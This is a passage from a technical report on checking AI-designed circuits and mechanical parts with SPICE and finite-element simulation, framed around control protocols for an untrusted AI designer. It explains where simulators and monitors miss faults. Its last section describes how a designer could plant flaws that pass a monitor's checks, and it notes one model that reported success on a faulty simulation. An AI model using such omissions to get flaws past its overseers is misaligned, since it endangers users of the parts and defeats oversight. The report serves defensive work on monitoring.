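where h is the length of the step. Each step then gives another set of equations for Newton's method. The trapezoidal method is more accurate because it averages the current at the start and end of the step. If a capacitor discharges through a resistor and h is a tenth of the circuit's time constant, backward Euler overstates the voltage left after one time constant by 4.8%, and the trapezoidal method is wrong by less than 0.1%. SPICE estimates the error of each step from the curvature of the waveform and shortens the step if the estimate is too large.

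The choice of integration method can hide a fault in a simulated circuit. Backward Euler damps oscillations that a real circuit would sustain. With twenty steps per cycle, it shrinks a steady oscillation to 39% of its amplitude in one cycle, so an unstable amplifier could look stable. The trapezoidal method preserves the oscillation but sometimes adds false ringing after a sudden change. A monitor can guard against both errors by choosing the method and the maximum step size, then repeating the run with shorter steps.

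AC analysis replaces every transistor with a linear approximation around its steady voltages, so the computed output is always proportional to the input. For an amplifier with a gain of 1,000 and a 1-volt test input, the program reports an output of 1,000 volts even if the supply is 1.8 volts. Only a transient run with a realistic signal shows the output hitting the supply limit.

### Transistor models, corners and random variation

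A compact model is the set of equations that gives a transistor's currents and charges from its dimensions, temperature and terminal voltages. Modern models have hundreds of parameters, which engineers fit to measurements of test transistors. The simplest textbook version gives the current as

I = ½ k (W/L)(V_gs − V_t)²,

where W and L are the transistor's width and length, V_gs is the gate voltage, V_t is the threshold at which it starts to conduct, and k depends on the process. Suppose the gate is 0.20 volts above the threshold in the model, but the real threshold is 0.02 volts higher than the model's. The current is then (0.18/0.20)² = 81% of the predicted value. A model can also match the measured current well and still misjudge how steeply it changes with voltage. An amplifier's gain depends on those slopes.

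Factories cannot make every transistor the same, so the process design kit (PDK) includes models for fast and slow versions. Five combinations of fast and slow transistors, three supply voltages and three temperatures make 45 sets of conditions, called corners, which multiply the number of checks. *Long-Horizon Analog Design Bench* runs between 11 and 2,083 checks on a circuit, depending on the task.

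Corner simulations usually shift all transistors of one type together, so they treat neighbouring transistors as identical, however small they are. In practice neighbours differ, which causes errors in an amplifier whose two inputs should match exactly. The typical difference in threshold voltage between two adjacent transistors is roughly A/√(WL), where W and L are the channel width and length and A is a constant for the manufacturing process. If A is 5 millivolt-micrometres, two transistors of 1 square micrometre each differ by about 5 millivolts, and two that are four times as large differ by about 2.5 millivolts.

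Monte Carlo simulation covers this gap. The program gives every transistor its own random variation, simulates the circuit, and repeats the process hundreds or thousands of times. A clean result still leaves room for failures. If a fraction p of all possible chips would fail, the probability that N independent samples contain no failure is (1 − p)^N. Setting this to 5% gives the largest failure rate consistent with a clean run at 95% confidence:

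p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N) ≈ 3/N.

With no failures in 1,000 samples, the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.3%, or about 3,000 faulty chips in a million. A single failure raises the limit to about 0.47%. To show with the same confidence that fewer than one chip in a million fails, the monitor would need about three million samples without a failure. At three minutes each, roughly the longest the Analog Design Bench Team allows for one simulation, these would take 17 years on one machine.

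Repeated circuits need much lower failure rates than this. If a chip contains a million copies of a memory cell and 0.3% of them fail, every chip has about 3,000 bad cells. Engineers estimate these low rates by drawing extra samples from the extremes of the distribution and correcting for the extra draws. The method works if they have found all the combinations of variations that cause failure, but it can badly underestimate the rate if they have missed one.

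The 3/N limit applies to a hostile designer as well as an honest one, provided that the monitor draws fresh samples after receiving the design. It covers only the quantities that the monitor varies. For example, a chip might misbehave only when it receives one particular 32-bit word. A test of a thousand random words would have about a 1 in 4.3 million chance of including that word, so the transistor samples could all pass while the hidden behaviour remained.

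### What a SPICE run leaves out

A correct testbench can still miss a fault that appears only under conditions it doesn't simulate. An amplifier that is stable with a load of 1 picofarad may oscillate with 10, and a regulator that handles a steady current may overshoot when the current suddenly stops. The specification should therefore state the full permitted range of loads and inputs, along with events such as start-up, shutdown and recovery from overload. Even then, the monitor simulates only some points in that range.

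Before layout, a SPICE netlist usually treats each wire as a perfect conductor. A wire 1 millimetre long and 0.14 micrometres wide, on a layer with a resistance of 0.125 ohms per square, is about 7,100 squares long and so has a resistance of nearly 900 ohms. With 0.2 femtofarads of capacitance per micrometre, it delays a signal by about 70 picoseconds, which the schematic simulation omits. *Long-Horizon Analog Design Bench* excludes layout and wiring, so a pass there applies only to the schematic. Simulating again after extraction includes the wires, but the extraction can have faults, like the one that inflated the signal quality of Yoshioka's converter.

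Ordinary simulation also assumes that each transistor is new. Over years of use, heat and electric fields trap charge in the insulation under the gate, which raises the threshold voltage. A rise of 0.02 volts would cut the current in the earlier example by 19%. Ageing simulators estimate the stress on each transistor during typical operation, project the change over the product's life and simulate the circuit again with the changed values. The forecast depends on the assumed temperature and workload, so these assumptions should be kept in the monitor's files rather than the designer's.

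Finally, the circuit may use devices outside the model's validity range. The benchmark run in which the simulator returned no answer had two output transistors 4 micrometres wide, each with 10,000 copies in parallel, for a combined width of 40 millimetres per transistor. A less extreme mistake can go unnoticed because the model's equations continue smoothly past the last measured voltage or temperature. A monitor can record every transistor's dimensions, temperature and voltages during the run, compare them with the range stated in the PDK, and escalate any that fall outside it.

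### How finite-element analysis solves a part

The elements of a finite-element mesh meet at points called nodes. The unknowns are the distances that the nodes move under load. Element functions fill in the movement between them. For a simple bar element of length ℓ, the displacement at a distance x from one end is

u(x) = (1 − x/ℓ)u₁ + (x/ℓ)u₂,

where u₁ and u₂ are the displacements of its two ends. The strain, which is the stretch per unit length, is (u₂ − u₁)/ℓ throughout the element. Multiplying it by the material's stiffness E gives the stress. The force needed to stretch the whole element by one unit is EA/ℓ, where A is the cross-section. The program combines these element stiffnesses in a matrix K and solves K u = f, where f lists the forces on the nodes.

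Suppose a steel bar 200 millimetres long hangs from a fixed support and carries a load of 10,000 newtons spread evenly along its length. Its cross-section is 100 square millimetres and E is 200,000 megapascals. The true stress falls steadily from 100 megapascals at the top to zero at the bottom. With two elements, the middle node receives 5,000 newtons and the bottom node 2,500, and the remaining 2,500 go directly into the support. If u₂ and u₃ are the displacements of the middle and bottom nodes, the equations are

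200,000(2u₂ − u₃) = 5,000
200,000(u₃ − u₂) = 2,500.

The solution is u₂ = 0.0375 millimetres and u₃ = 0.05 millimetres, and both values are exact. But the calculated stress is 75 megapascals in the upper element and 25 in the lower one. Each stress is the average over its element's length, so the highest calculated value is 25% below the actual peak at the support.

When programs calculate stresses from displacements, a step called stress recovery, they usually smooth the results by averaging the stresses where elements meet. At the middle of the bar, averaging gives the correct value of 50 megapascals. It cannot correct the value at the top, because only one element touches that node. Real parts often have their highest stress at a surface or a support, where averaging helps least. An analysis that underestimated the stress in a concrete wall contributed to the loss of the Sleipner A offshore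 platform in 1991.

More elaborate elements let the stress vary inside them, so a model needs fewer of them for the same accuracy. Some simple elements have errors that depend on how the material is arranged, and shape optimizers can exploit these errors. For example, such elements can overestimate the stiffness of checkerboard layouts.

Boundary conditions describe how the surroundings hold and load the part. Without supports, the equations have no unique solution, because the part could drift without deforming. Supports that exist only in the model can produce false stresses. *AI agents can redesign engineering parts* describes the simulation of a magnesium stent, a mesh-like tube that holds a narrowed blood vessel open. Three support points keep the tube in place while it expands, but they artificially load six of its sixty bends. The team therefore also calculated the main score without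 those six bends.

The stent also shows how much computation a realistic analysis can take. It bends far enough to change its own stiffness, its metal yields, and it presses against the cylinder that expands it, so the program has to apply the expansion in small steps and use Newton's method at each step, much as SPICE does. With about 37,000 elements, one simulation takes about two hours on one processor core.

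### Refining the mesh

The usual test for mesh error is to repeat the analysis with smaller elements. Suppose a bracket has a stress limit of 100 megapascals, and the monitor halves the element size twice. The second column below gives the peak stress at a smoothly rounded corner, and the third gives the peak stress if the corner were drawn perfectly sharp.

| Element size | Rounded corner (MPa) | Sharp corner (MPa) |
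|---|---|---|
| 4 mm | 72 | 72 |
| 2 mm | 88 | 99 |
| 1 mm | 96 | 135 |

At the rounded corner, halving the element size raises the calculated stress by 16 megapascals, and halving it again adds 8. If each further halving adds half as much as the one before, the remaining increases of 4 + 2 + 1 + … total 8, and the peak approaches 104 megapascals. The bracket is therefore within its stress limit on the finest mesh but would exceed it with small enough elements.

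For meshes that halve in size each time, with peak stresses σ₁, σ₂ and σ₃, the general calculation is

p = log₂[(σ₂ − σ₁)/(σ₃ − σ₂)]
σ_limit = σ₃ + (σ₃ − σ₂)/(2^p − 1).

Here p is the order of convergence, which equals 1 for the bracket, so halving the element size halves the error. The third mesh matters because an analyst who ran only the two finest meshes and assumed an order of 2 would calculate 96 + 8/3 = 98.7 megapascals and accept the bracket. As a precaution, analysts commonly multiply the remaining error estimated from the three meshes by 1.25, which gives an upper value of 106 megapascals.

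A control protocol should apply the limit to the extrapolated stress plus its error allowance. The extrapolation takes considerable computation, because halving the element size in a solid part multiplies the number of elements by eight. One such refinement would lengthen a two-hour simulation like the stent's to sixteen hours, even if run time grew only in proportion to the number of elements.

The sharp corner behaves differently because the equations of linear elasticity give it an infinite stress. Near an ideal right-angled inside corner, the stress grows roughly as 1/r^0.456, where r is the distance from the corner. Smaller elements sample the stress closer to the corner, so each halving of element size multiplies the reported peak by about 1.37. Each increase is larger than the last, and the extrapolation formula gives an absurd peak stress of −9 megapascals. On the coarsest mesh, though,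 the corner passes with a reported peak of 72 megapascals.

Real corners are slightly rounded, and ductile metals yield before the stress becomes extreme. The engineer can model the actual radius, or use a fracture calculation if the corner is effectively a crack. A protocol should escalate any result in which the stress keeps rising as the mesh is refined and the increases do not shrink. The designer should not control the mesh settings, because whoever sets the element size at a sharp corner can produce almost any stress value.

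Because peak values can be unstable, some analysts measure a group of highly stressed places instead. In *AI agents can redesign engineering parts*, the stent team's main score is the 90th percentile of strain across the sixty bends, with each bend represented by its five most strained elements. Rebuilding and remeshing nearly identical stents changed the score by at most 0.003, so the team treated differences below 0.004, or 2.5% of the original score, as noise. The percentile does not show how far the six worst bends exceed it, and a crack can start at a single spot, so the team also reported the most strained bend and element of each method's best design.

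### What a finite-element result leaves out

A finite-element result can converge as the mesh is refined and still be wrong, because refinement does not correct a wrong load or support. For example, if a beam carries a weight at its centre, the highest bending stress with both ends rigidly fixed is half what it would be if the ends could rotate freely. An analyst who models bolted ends as rigid could therefore understate the stress by up to a factor of two.

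Language models can make such set-up errors without detecting them. In one test from *AI agents can redesign engineering parts*, six models had to write their own simulation of a bar whose best design was already known. Five produced a working study in most of their sessions. The weakest model accepted simulations that ran without errors but measured something other than what was intended, and it reported success.

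A stress analysis can also miss how a part will fail. A steel strut 1 metre long and 10 millimetres square, with ends that can rotate, buckles sideways at about 1,645 newtons, when the compressive stress is only 16 megapascals. If the steel yields at 250 megapascals, a stress check would suggest that the strut could carry fifteen times that load. A separate buckling calculation finds the problem, which is why the vehicle frames in Son and colleagues' work had to meet a buckling limit as well as a stress limit. The buckling calculation normally assumes a perfectly straight strut, and real struts buckle at somewhat lower loads.

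Fatigue is failure under repeated loads that would be harmless if applied only once. For welded steel, the number of load cycles to failure is roughly proportional to 1/S³, where S is the range of stress in each cycle. If the bracket's stress range is 104 megapascals rather than 96, its life is about 21% shorter. A small mesh error can therefore matter more for a part's lifetime than for its strength.

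Contact between parts is difficult to simulate because the program has to work out which surfaces touch and how they slide. Analysts often save time by gluing the surfaces together in the model. Two bolted plates then resist being pulled apart across their whole shared face, although real plates would separate and leave the bolts to carry the load. A protocol can require a list of all glued surfaces and a check for any that carry tension.

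Material properties vary between batches. If a metal's average strength is 300 megapascals with a standard deviation of 15, and strengths follow a normal distribution, about 2.3% of parts stressed to 270 megapascals will be too weak. A part may also be strained beyond the range of the published data. The stent's material model comes from a single tensile test and holds the stress constant beyond the last measured strain. One shape from a conventional optimizer reached about 2.7 times that strain. A limit on stress cannot detect this, because the reported stress stops rising. The team separately counted the elements strained beyond the data, and a monitor could do the same.

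The analyzed shape also has no defects unless someone adds them. Castings contain pores, welds contain small cracks, and machining leaves scratches. In a wide plate under tension, a small round hole triples the stress at its edge, so a defect too small to appear in the drawing can determine where the part breaks. Engineers allow for this with safety factors and inspections of the finished part, neither of which comes from the solver.

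### Verification and validation

Some of these errors come from solving the equations inaccurately, and others from using the wrong equations. NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024) defines verification as determining whether a model complies with its specifications, and validation as determining how accurately it represents the real world for its intended use. For the hanging bar, verification would establish that the stated load produces a stress of 100 megapascals in the model, and validation would establish that the stress in a real bar, with its real support and load, is close to that.

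Verification consists of code verification, which tests the program, and solution verification, which tests the accuracy of a particular run. Refining the bracket's mesh is solution verification, so someone has to repeat it for every new design.

The method of manufactured solutions is a strong test of the code in which the tester starts with an answer and works backwards to the problem. For a bar of length 1 with EA = 1, fixed at both ends, the chosen displacement might be sin(πx). Substituting this into the bar's equation, −u″ = f, gives the load that would produce it, f = π² sin(πx). The tester runs the program with that load and compares the result with the sine curve. With simple elements, halving the element size should cut the overall displacement error to a quarter and the stress error to a half. If the errors fall more slowly, the code probably contains a mistake, even if the results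 look reasonable.

The chosen answer need not be physically realistic, so the tester can make it complicated enough to use every term in the equations. This is useful if an AI system has edited the solver, because the monitor can choose new test problems after the code is final. The method tests only the features that the problem uses, so a problem involving a bar without contact doesn't test the contact code. The method could also miss a deliberate change that takes effect only for one unusual input.

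Error estimators gauge the accuracy of a single run. One type compares raw stresses with smoothed ones; a large difference suggests that the mesh is too coarse. Another measures how far the calculated forces are from balance inside the elements and across their boundaries. Programs use these estimates to place smaller elements where the error seems largest.

Estimators can fail on a very coarse mesh. If a single element represents the hanging bar, the program reports 50 megapascals everywhere. Smoothing changes nothing, so the first type of estimator reports no error, although the true peak is twice as high. Estimators also measure only the error from dividing the part into elements. If the load is wrong, the estimated error can be close to zero while the computed stress is far from the real stress.

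Verification should come before validation because errors can cancel. Suppose a coarse mesh lowers a calculated stress by 8% and an overestimated load raises it by about the same amount. The result matches a measurement, but only until the shape or the mesh changes. In the handbook that accompanies the standard, NASA (2026) warns that people who skip verification may declare a model valid when it still contains errors.

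For validation, NASA requires a record of the range of inputs over which the model agrees with its reference data. At a minimum, the uncertainty intervals of the simulation and the measurement must overlap. This test is lenient by itself. A simulated stress of 96 ± 10 megapascals overlaps a measured 110 ± 8, and a less certain simulation would overlap it more easily. Each project must also record its own acceptance criteria. If the designer is untrusted, someone else should set these criteria before the comparison.

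Measurements used to tune a model are not an independent test of it. Blind prediction challenges avoid this problem by collecting predictions before releasing the measurements.

The reference can also be a more detailed model. One of the AI-designed stents in *AI agents can redesign engineering parts* scored 25% better than the original in the two-hour simulation. That simulation leaves out damage to the metal and the step in which a surgeon's tool squeezes the stent onto its balloon. In a model that includes both and takes 17 to 39 hours to run, the improvement was 14%. The new stent also had 63% less predicted damage at the worst spot, but it needed about 16% more force to squeeze, and its neighbouring bends touched when it was fully squeezed. The two models used different magnesium alloys, so the omissions may not explain the whole difference in the score. The comparison supports the claim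 that the new stent is better, but it doesn't include any measurement of a real one.

### Credibility standards

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) publishes the main standards for this work in solid mechanics. The current edition of its *Standard for Verification and Validation in Computational Solid Mechanics* (2025) reaffirms a 2019 text and offers a common language, a conceptual framework and general guidance. *Overview of the Guide for Verification and Validation in Computational Solid Mechanics* says the most common misconception about that standard's predecessor was that it would provide a definitive step-by-step procedure. A companion document, ASME's *The Role of Uncertainty Quantification in Verification and Validation* (2022), covers how to estimate uncertainty. NASA lists separate ASME standards for medical devices and for fluid flow and heat transfer.

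NASA's standard applies to every kind of simulation. The agency wrote the first version partly in response to the investigation of the Columbia space shuttle accident. Most of the current version's 43 requirements oblige the responsible people to record something, such as the model's assumptions, limits or known defects. Anyone who uses a model outside its validated range must attach a warning that states which limit they exceeded, by how much and with what likely effect.

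The standard rates a model and its results on eleven factors, each from 0 to 4. For validation, level 1 means the concept behind the model suits the problem. Level 2 requires agreement with data from a similar system, level 3 with data from the real system in a representative environment, and level 4 with data covering the real system's full operating range. A more detailed model can replace the measurements if it satisfies the same conditions itself. The simulation of an AI-designed bracket can normally reach only level 2 before the bracket exists. A project could claim a higher level by defining the "real system" as a whole class of brackets, which the standard allows.

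NASA sets no minimum level. Each project chooses its own thresholds and must report any shortfall to the decision-makers. ESRD, a company that sells finite-element software, points out that the ratings describe the maturity of the process, not the size of the prediction error, so a simulation rated 3 could predict a stress that is wrong by 5% or by 30%.

These standards are designed for analysts who may be careless or overconfident but report truthfully. NASA recommends, for example, that the program copy all its inputs to a log file so that people can find typing errors and other mistakes. It also asks for the analysts' qualifications and recommends including dissenting opinions. Almost all of this evidence comes from the people who built or ran the model. An untrusted designer that controlled the analysis could therefore meet the requirements with a complete set of records describing the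 wrong load.

Independent review offers more protection. At the highest level of NASA's review factor for model development, outside reviewers must reproduce the validation results. But the standard does not require any technical review, only a record of the reviews that take place. If the designer is untrusted, the protocol should require independent reproduction and have the monitor generate the logs, warnings and error estimates from its own run.

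In the 2026 handbook, NASA adds guidance on AI that distinguishes cases in which AI is the model, produces inputs for a model, or automates a step in the work. NASA asks assessors to consider how each use affects credibility. An AI-designed part falls under the second case because its geometry is an input. The standard calls for the input's pedigree, a traceable record of where it came from and how it changed. A pedigree can show which agent produced the file, but the monitor still has to measure the shape and take the loads and material data from a source the agent does not control.

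## How optimization finds a simulator's errors

Validation shows how closely a solver's predictions match measurements on the designs someone chose to measure. Suppose a solver predicts the strength of ordinary brackets to within about 5%, and is too high as often as it is too low. If an AI designer tries 1,000 brackets and submits the one with the highest predicted strength, that bracket is not ordinary, because the selection favours brackets the solver overrates as well as strong ones. The predicted strength doesn't show whether the chosen bracket is strong or overrated.

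### The optimizer's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that people who pick the option with the best estimate should expect disappointment on average. This is true even if the estimates are unbiased, which means that the errors for any one option average out to zero. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof. Let v be a bracket's true strength and s its score. Call the bracket with the highest score w and the bracket that is truly strongest b. Then

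s_w − v_w ≥ s_w − v_b ≥ s_b − v_b.

The first inequality holds because b is at least as strong as w, and the second because w scored at least as high as b. The solver's results don't affect which bracket is strongest, so b's error, on the right, averages zero. The winner's error, on the left, must therefore average at least zero.

The size of the effect depends on how many candidates the designer tries. Suppose n brackets are equally strong and the solver's errors are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviation σ. The probability that all n errors fall below x standard deviations is F(x)ⁿ, where F is the cumulative normal distribution and f is its density. The largest error then averages σ × m(n), where

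m(n) = ∫ x · n F(x)^(n−1) f(x) dx.

| Candidates tried | m(n) | Average overrating of the winner if σ = 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0% |
| 3 | 0.85 | 4% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 8% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 13% |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 16% |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 24% |

The highest-scoring of 1,000 brackets therefore appears about 16% stronger than it is. Suppose each bracket actually breaks at 10,000 newtons, and the control protocol requires at least 11,000. The solver overestimates a given bracket's strength by 10% or more only 2.3% of the time, so a designer that submitted one bracket at random would rarely pass. But about 23 of the 1,000 would pass, and the designer needs to find only one of them.

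A search can select among a solver's errors even when they aren't random in the everyday sense. Most solvers give the same answer each time they analyze the same bracket, but the errors differ from one bracket to the next.

A second solver would help only to the extent that its errors are independent of the first solver's. Suppose the two solvers' errors have the same spread and a correlation of 0.5. The second solver's error on any bracket is then half the first solver's error plus an independent part. The search selected brackets by the first solver's score, so the independent part still averages zero for the winner. The second solver therefore overrates the winner by about 8%, half of the first solver's 16%.

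### How much of the winner's lead is real

The winner is overrated most when the candidates are equally strong. Smith and Winkler also considered three options whose true values are evenly spaced. The winner's average overrating falls from 0.85 standard deviations with equal options to 0.54 when the spacing is one standard deviation of the estimates, and to 0.07 when it is three. The original paper gave 0.22 for a spacing of one, which Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected after a reader noticed an error in their simulation.

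*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for many candidates of differing quality. If S is the standard deviation of the scores and h² is the share of their variance that comes from real differences, the winner's average overrating is

(1 − h²) × S × m(n).

Suppose the true strengths of the 1,000 brackets vary by 5%, as much as the solver's errors do. Then h² is 0.5 and S is about 7.1%. The winner appears about 23% stronger than the average bracket, but only half of that lead, about 11%, is real. The search is still worthwhile, but it is a mistake to compare the winner's score with the limit without accounting for the selection.

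Smith and Winkler propose combining each estimate with a prior expectation. For these brackets, the monitor would halve the winner's lead. The monitor may not know how many candidates the designer tried, and this correction doesn't require that number. It does require knowing how widely the true strengths and the solver's errors vary, and Ben-Haim asks where those probabilities are supposed to come from. An untrusted designer makes that question harder to answer because it chooses the candidates.

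An agent that revises a single design and keeps each change that raises the score runs a similar risk. Suppose a change weakens the bracket by 5%, and the solver's comparison of the two versions has a standard error of 5%. The change will look like an improvement about 16% of the time. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* calculates that the average error in those cases is 1.53 times the standard error, or about 7.6% here.

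Errors that all candidates share have less effect on the choice. If the load in the model is 5% too low, every bracket looks too strong, but none gains an advantage. If the errors of any two candidates have a correlation of 0.75, the extra overrating from picking the best of 1,000 equally strong brackets falls from 16% to 8%. The shared error remains, and only comparison with reality or a better model would reveal it.

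### Errors that grow where the search goes

A large safety margin would protect against the errors described so far. If designs needed a computed strength 30% above the requirement, only about one in a thousand searches through a million brackets, each slightly too weak, would produce a false acceptance. But this figure assumes that the errors follow a normal distribution. A solver can be accurate on familiar designs but badly wrong about a few unfamiliar ones, and an optimizer can be led directly to those by pursuing a higher score.

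*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs an extreme example in which a model passes the usual accuracy tests, but the option it ranks highest has no value. The tests used ordinary cases, and choosing the option it ranked highest moved the model away from them.

Engineers can measure this effect in surrogates, which are learned models that imitate a slower physics solver, by running the solver on the design the surrogate rated best. A surrogate is itself a form of AI, so it would not be a non-AI monitor. *ShapeBench* (Fazliani, Chawla and colleagues, 2026) describes a surrogate for aircraft wing sections whose average error in drag is only 0.37% when the air flows smoothly over the surface. In a search for the section with the highest ratio of lift to drag, the surrogate was wrong about the best design's ratio by about 9%, and by up to 18% for some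 designs found along the way. These errors are not directly comparable with the 0.37%, because dividing lift by a small drag magnifies errors. When the task was to minimize drag across several flight conditions, the surrogate and the solver differed by at most 2.67%. *ShapeBench* also reports a search for low-drag cars, in which every optimizer found shapes with very low predicted drag but unrealistic, drooping rear ends.

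The search can also reach regions where the surrogate has seen little data. *Simplified Swarm Optimization for Surrogate-Assisted Reliability Design* (2026) describes a search for electronic power modules with low stress in their ceramic layer. In the first round, the surrogate underestimated stress by about a quarter for the designs with the lowest predicted stress. Its three largest errors on test designs involved thin ceramic with thick copper on both faces, a combination that appeared only once in the training data. Finite-element results for the designs the optimizer favoured were then added to the training data in two rounds, which removed most of the error in the best trade-off designs. *HFORD* (2026) calls the same problem in chip inductors an "optimization illusion": the surrogate predicts an almost perfect match to the target, but an electromagnetic simulation shows a large miss.

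Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested whole aircraft wings in *WingBench*. One method searched with the surrogate alone and then ran a fluid simulation on the 32 wings that the surrogate ranked highest. None of those simulations returned a valid score at low lift, while 26% did at medium lift and 37% did at high lift. Programs trained to predict which simulations would fail also became less reliable on the optimizers' wings, and in some tasks they did worse than chance. A failed simulation leaves the surrogate's high score unconfirmed, so a protocol that never counts a missing result as a pass would reject the wing, even though it might still be able to fly.

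### Checkerboards

Finite-element programs that involve no learned model can have the same weakness. Topology optimization divides a region into small elements and sets how much material to put in each, usually to make the part as stiff as possible for a given weight. With simple elements, it often produces a checkerboard of alternating solid and empty squares. A part made of solid squares that touch only at their corners would be very weak, but the program calculates that it is stiff.

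The error comes from the four-node square element. Its edges stay straight, and it passes force to neighbours through the nodes at its corners. Two solid squares that touch at a corner share a node, so the program models them as firmly joined. When a load stretches the whole pattern evenly, the two solid squares at each node pull on it with equal and opposite forces, so the nodes balance and each solid square stretches as it would inside a solid block. The calculated stiffness is half that of solid material in every direction. Straight bars with the same total weight could be that stiff along their length, but no real arrangement of half the material is that stiff in all directions. A real checkerboard would offer almost no resistance, because all the force would have to pass through points with no width.

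The same error is easy to calculate for heat flow through a checkerboard, because the equations have an exact solution. The checkerboard's conductivity is the geometric mean of its two materials' conductivities. If one material conducts 1% as well as the other, the checkerboard conducts √(1 × 0.01) = 10% as well as the better material. A program that uses one simple element per square calculates the ordinary average instead, which is 50.5%.

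An optimizer can find the checkerboard through a series of small improvements. Many programs discourage half-dense material, which is hard to manufacture, by giving an element of density d a stiffness of only d³. A uniform density of 0.5 then has 12.5% of the solid stiffness. If the optimizer shifts a little material so that neighbouring elements have densities of 0.6 and 0.4, the average stiffness rises to 14%. It reaches 26% at 0.8 and 0.2, and 50% at 1 and 0. Each step raises the score without changing the weight. The optimizer has no information about real parts beyond what is in the model, so it treats false gains like real ones.

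A filter removes the incentive by replacing each element's density with an average over its neighbourhood before the program calculates the stiffness. Averaging over blocks of three by three elements turns a full checkerboard into a nearly even grey, with densities of 0.56 and 0.44, and reduces its stiffness from 50% to about 13%. Bourdin (2001) gave a mathematical justification for this method. Smoothing only the finished design would be a mistake, because the reported stiffness would be that of the unsmoothed design, which nobody is going to build.

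Elements with eight or nine nodes also help. They let each square deform near its corners, which lowers a checkerboard's calculated stiffness, but they take longer to compute. Checkerboards can still appear if the program penalizes half-dense material strongly.

A monitor cannot assume that an untrusted designer used a filter. If it analyzes the finished shape with the same elements and mesh, it will calculate the same false stiffness, and so will a second vendor's solver with the same settings. The monitor can expose the error by dividing each square into smaller elements, because the calculated stiffness then falls with every refinement. Different mesh sizes can also lead the optimizer to qualitatively different designs, a related problem listed in Sigmund and Petersson's *Numerical instabilities in topology optimization*.

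### Evolved designs and their simulators

Researchers in evolutionary computation ran into such errors long before language-model agents existed. An evolutionary algorithm scores a population of designs, copies the best ones with random changes, and repeats this for many generations. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand accounts of these errors.

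In 1997, Robert Feldt evolved software to brake aircraft as they landed on a carrier. Feldt expected slow progress, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once, which led him to examine the simulator. The solutions applied a force too large for the computer to store, and the simulator sometimes recorded it as zero. Zero force meant no stress on the aircraft or pilot, so a braking system that would have destroyed the aircraft got a perfect score.

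Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots in a simulator that chose its own time step. It used longer steps for robots with fewer cells, assuming these were easier to simulate. The robots evolved to have very few cells. With such long steps, their lowest cells could sink into the ground before the program detected a collision and pushed them out again. This added energy, which the robots used to travel by vibrating. Evolution could not set the time step directly, but it could change it by changing the number of cells. Engineering software that automatically picks a mesh or time step also makes its settings depend on the design.

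Fixing one error in a simulator does not guarantee that the next search will give a valid result. William Punch and a group of physicists used an optimization algorithm to look for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, and it placed every atom at the same point. After the physicists corrected their energy model, the algorithm found another arrangement that broke a different physical law.

These stories cannot show how often optimizers exploit simulators, because Lehman and colleagues chose the 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions because they were interesting. Many of the simulators were research programs with few users. A commercial solver that thousands of engineers have used for decades probably has fewer exploitable bugs, but it still contains deliberate simplifications, which a search can exploit just as easily. Language-model agents have also exploited automatic graders.

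### A circuit evolved without a simulator

Thompson (1997), in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, evolved a circuit without a simulator. An evolutionary algorithm configured 100 cells of a real programmable chip and measured how well each version distinguished a 1-kilohertz signal from a 10-kilohertz one. The circuit had no clock and no outside components. After 5,000 generations and two to three weeks, it worked without visible error.

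Only 32 cells mattered. Some of them had no wired path to the output, but the circuit performed worse when Thompson held their values constant. These cells probably acted through the power supply or through electromagnetic coupling with their neighbours. A logic simulator would have left out these effects, and anyone tracing the connections would have concluded that the cells did nothing.

Testing on a real chip avoided simulation errors, but the search still adapted the circuits to the test conditions. When Thompson moved the best circuit to another part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%, though another circuit from the final population scored within 0.1% of perfect there. Lehman and colleagues write that the best circuit worked only at the temperature of the laboratory. Thompson's measurements show a weaker dependence on temperature. The circuit worked perfectly across the 10-degree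 range in which it had evolved, and made brief errors when the chip was hotter or colder. A design tuned on one specimen in one room may therefore work less well on another specimen or in other conditions.

### A designer that already knows what a check leaves out

All these searches depended on feedback, often from thousands of scored designs. A designer that intends to get a flaw past the monitor could instead use what it already knows about the simulator's limits. Textbooks and manuals explain what each tool leaves out, and a language model may have learned from them. If it also knows which conditions the monitor simulates, it can design a flaw that appears only under other conditions and pass on its first submission. Limiting the number of submissions would reduce the optimizer's curse but would not prevent this. Volkswagen's engineers used their knowledge of test conditions to write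 emissions software that recognised laboratory tests.

*Trustworthy Hardware from Untrusted Components* explains that hardware-security researchers have shown that malicious changes can pass standard chip checks. David Landoll says in Semiconductor Engineering that AI is no more dangerous than a very clever hacker with unlimited time, but that it could do three years of a hacker's work in three hours.

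The argument is strongest if the designer knows the monitor's exact tests. An honest designer needs much of the same information, because it can't meet a specification it hasn't seen, but it doesn't need every test input, load and temperature. If some of these stay hidden, a designer that knows only the general limits of SPICE can't be sure that a flawed design will pass. Suppose each flawed design has a 20% chance of failing an undisclosed test. The chance that ten such designs all pass is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, though a designer that needs only one flaw to succeed has much better odds.

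The designer must also predict what the flaw will do in the real world, usually without a simulator. For some flaws, a rough estimate is enough. The voltage regulator with ten vias needed at least 63, which anyone could calculate from the factory's published current limit. A designer that wanted a part to fail at a particular time would need much greater accuracy. Because the fatigue life of welded steel falls roughly with the cube of the stress range, a part meant to last four years will last about three if the real stress range is 10% above the designer's estimate, and about five and a half if it is 10% below. Uncertain loads and variations between welds would widen this spread considerably, so the part could break during acceptance testing or outlast the product. This uncertainty offers little protection if the designer would accept a failure at any time.

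To go undetected, a flaw that one tool misses must also pass every other check. A bracket too weak for the simulated load will fail the stress limit, so an undetected weakness must appear only under some other load. Extra logic hidden in a chip takes up area and power, and may show up when the monitor compares the chip with an independent specification. Each additional check leaves fewer places where a flaw could remain, provided the checks do not share the same omissions.

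Leaving something out can have few drawbacks for the designer. For example, using ten vias instead of 63 saves space, adds no suspicious circuitry and does not change the intended connections.

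## Experiments that compare solver predictions with measurements

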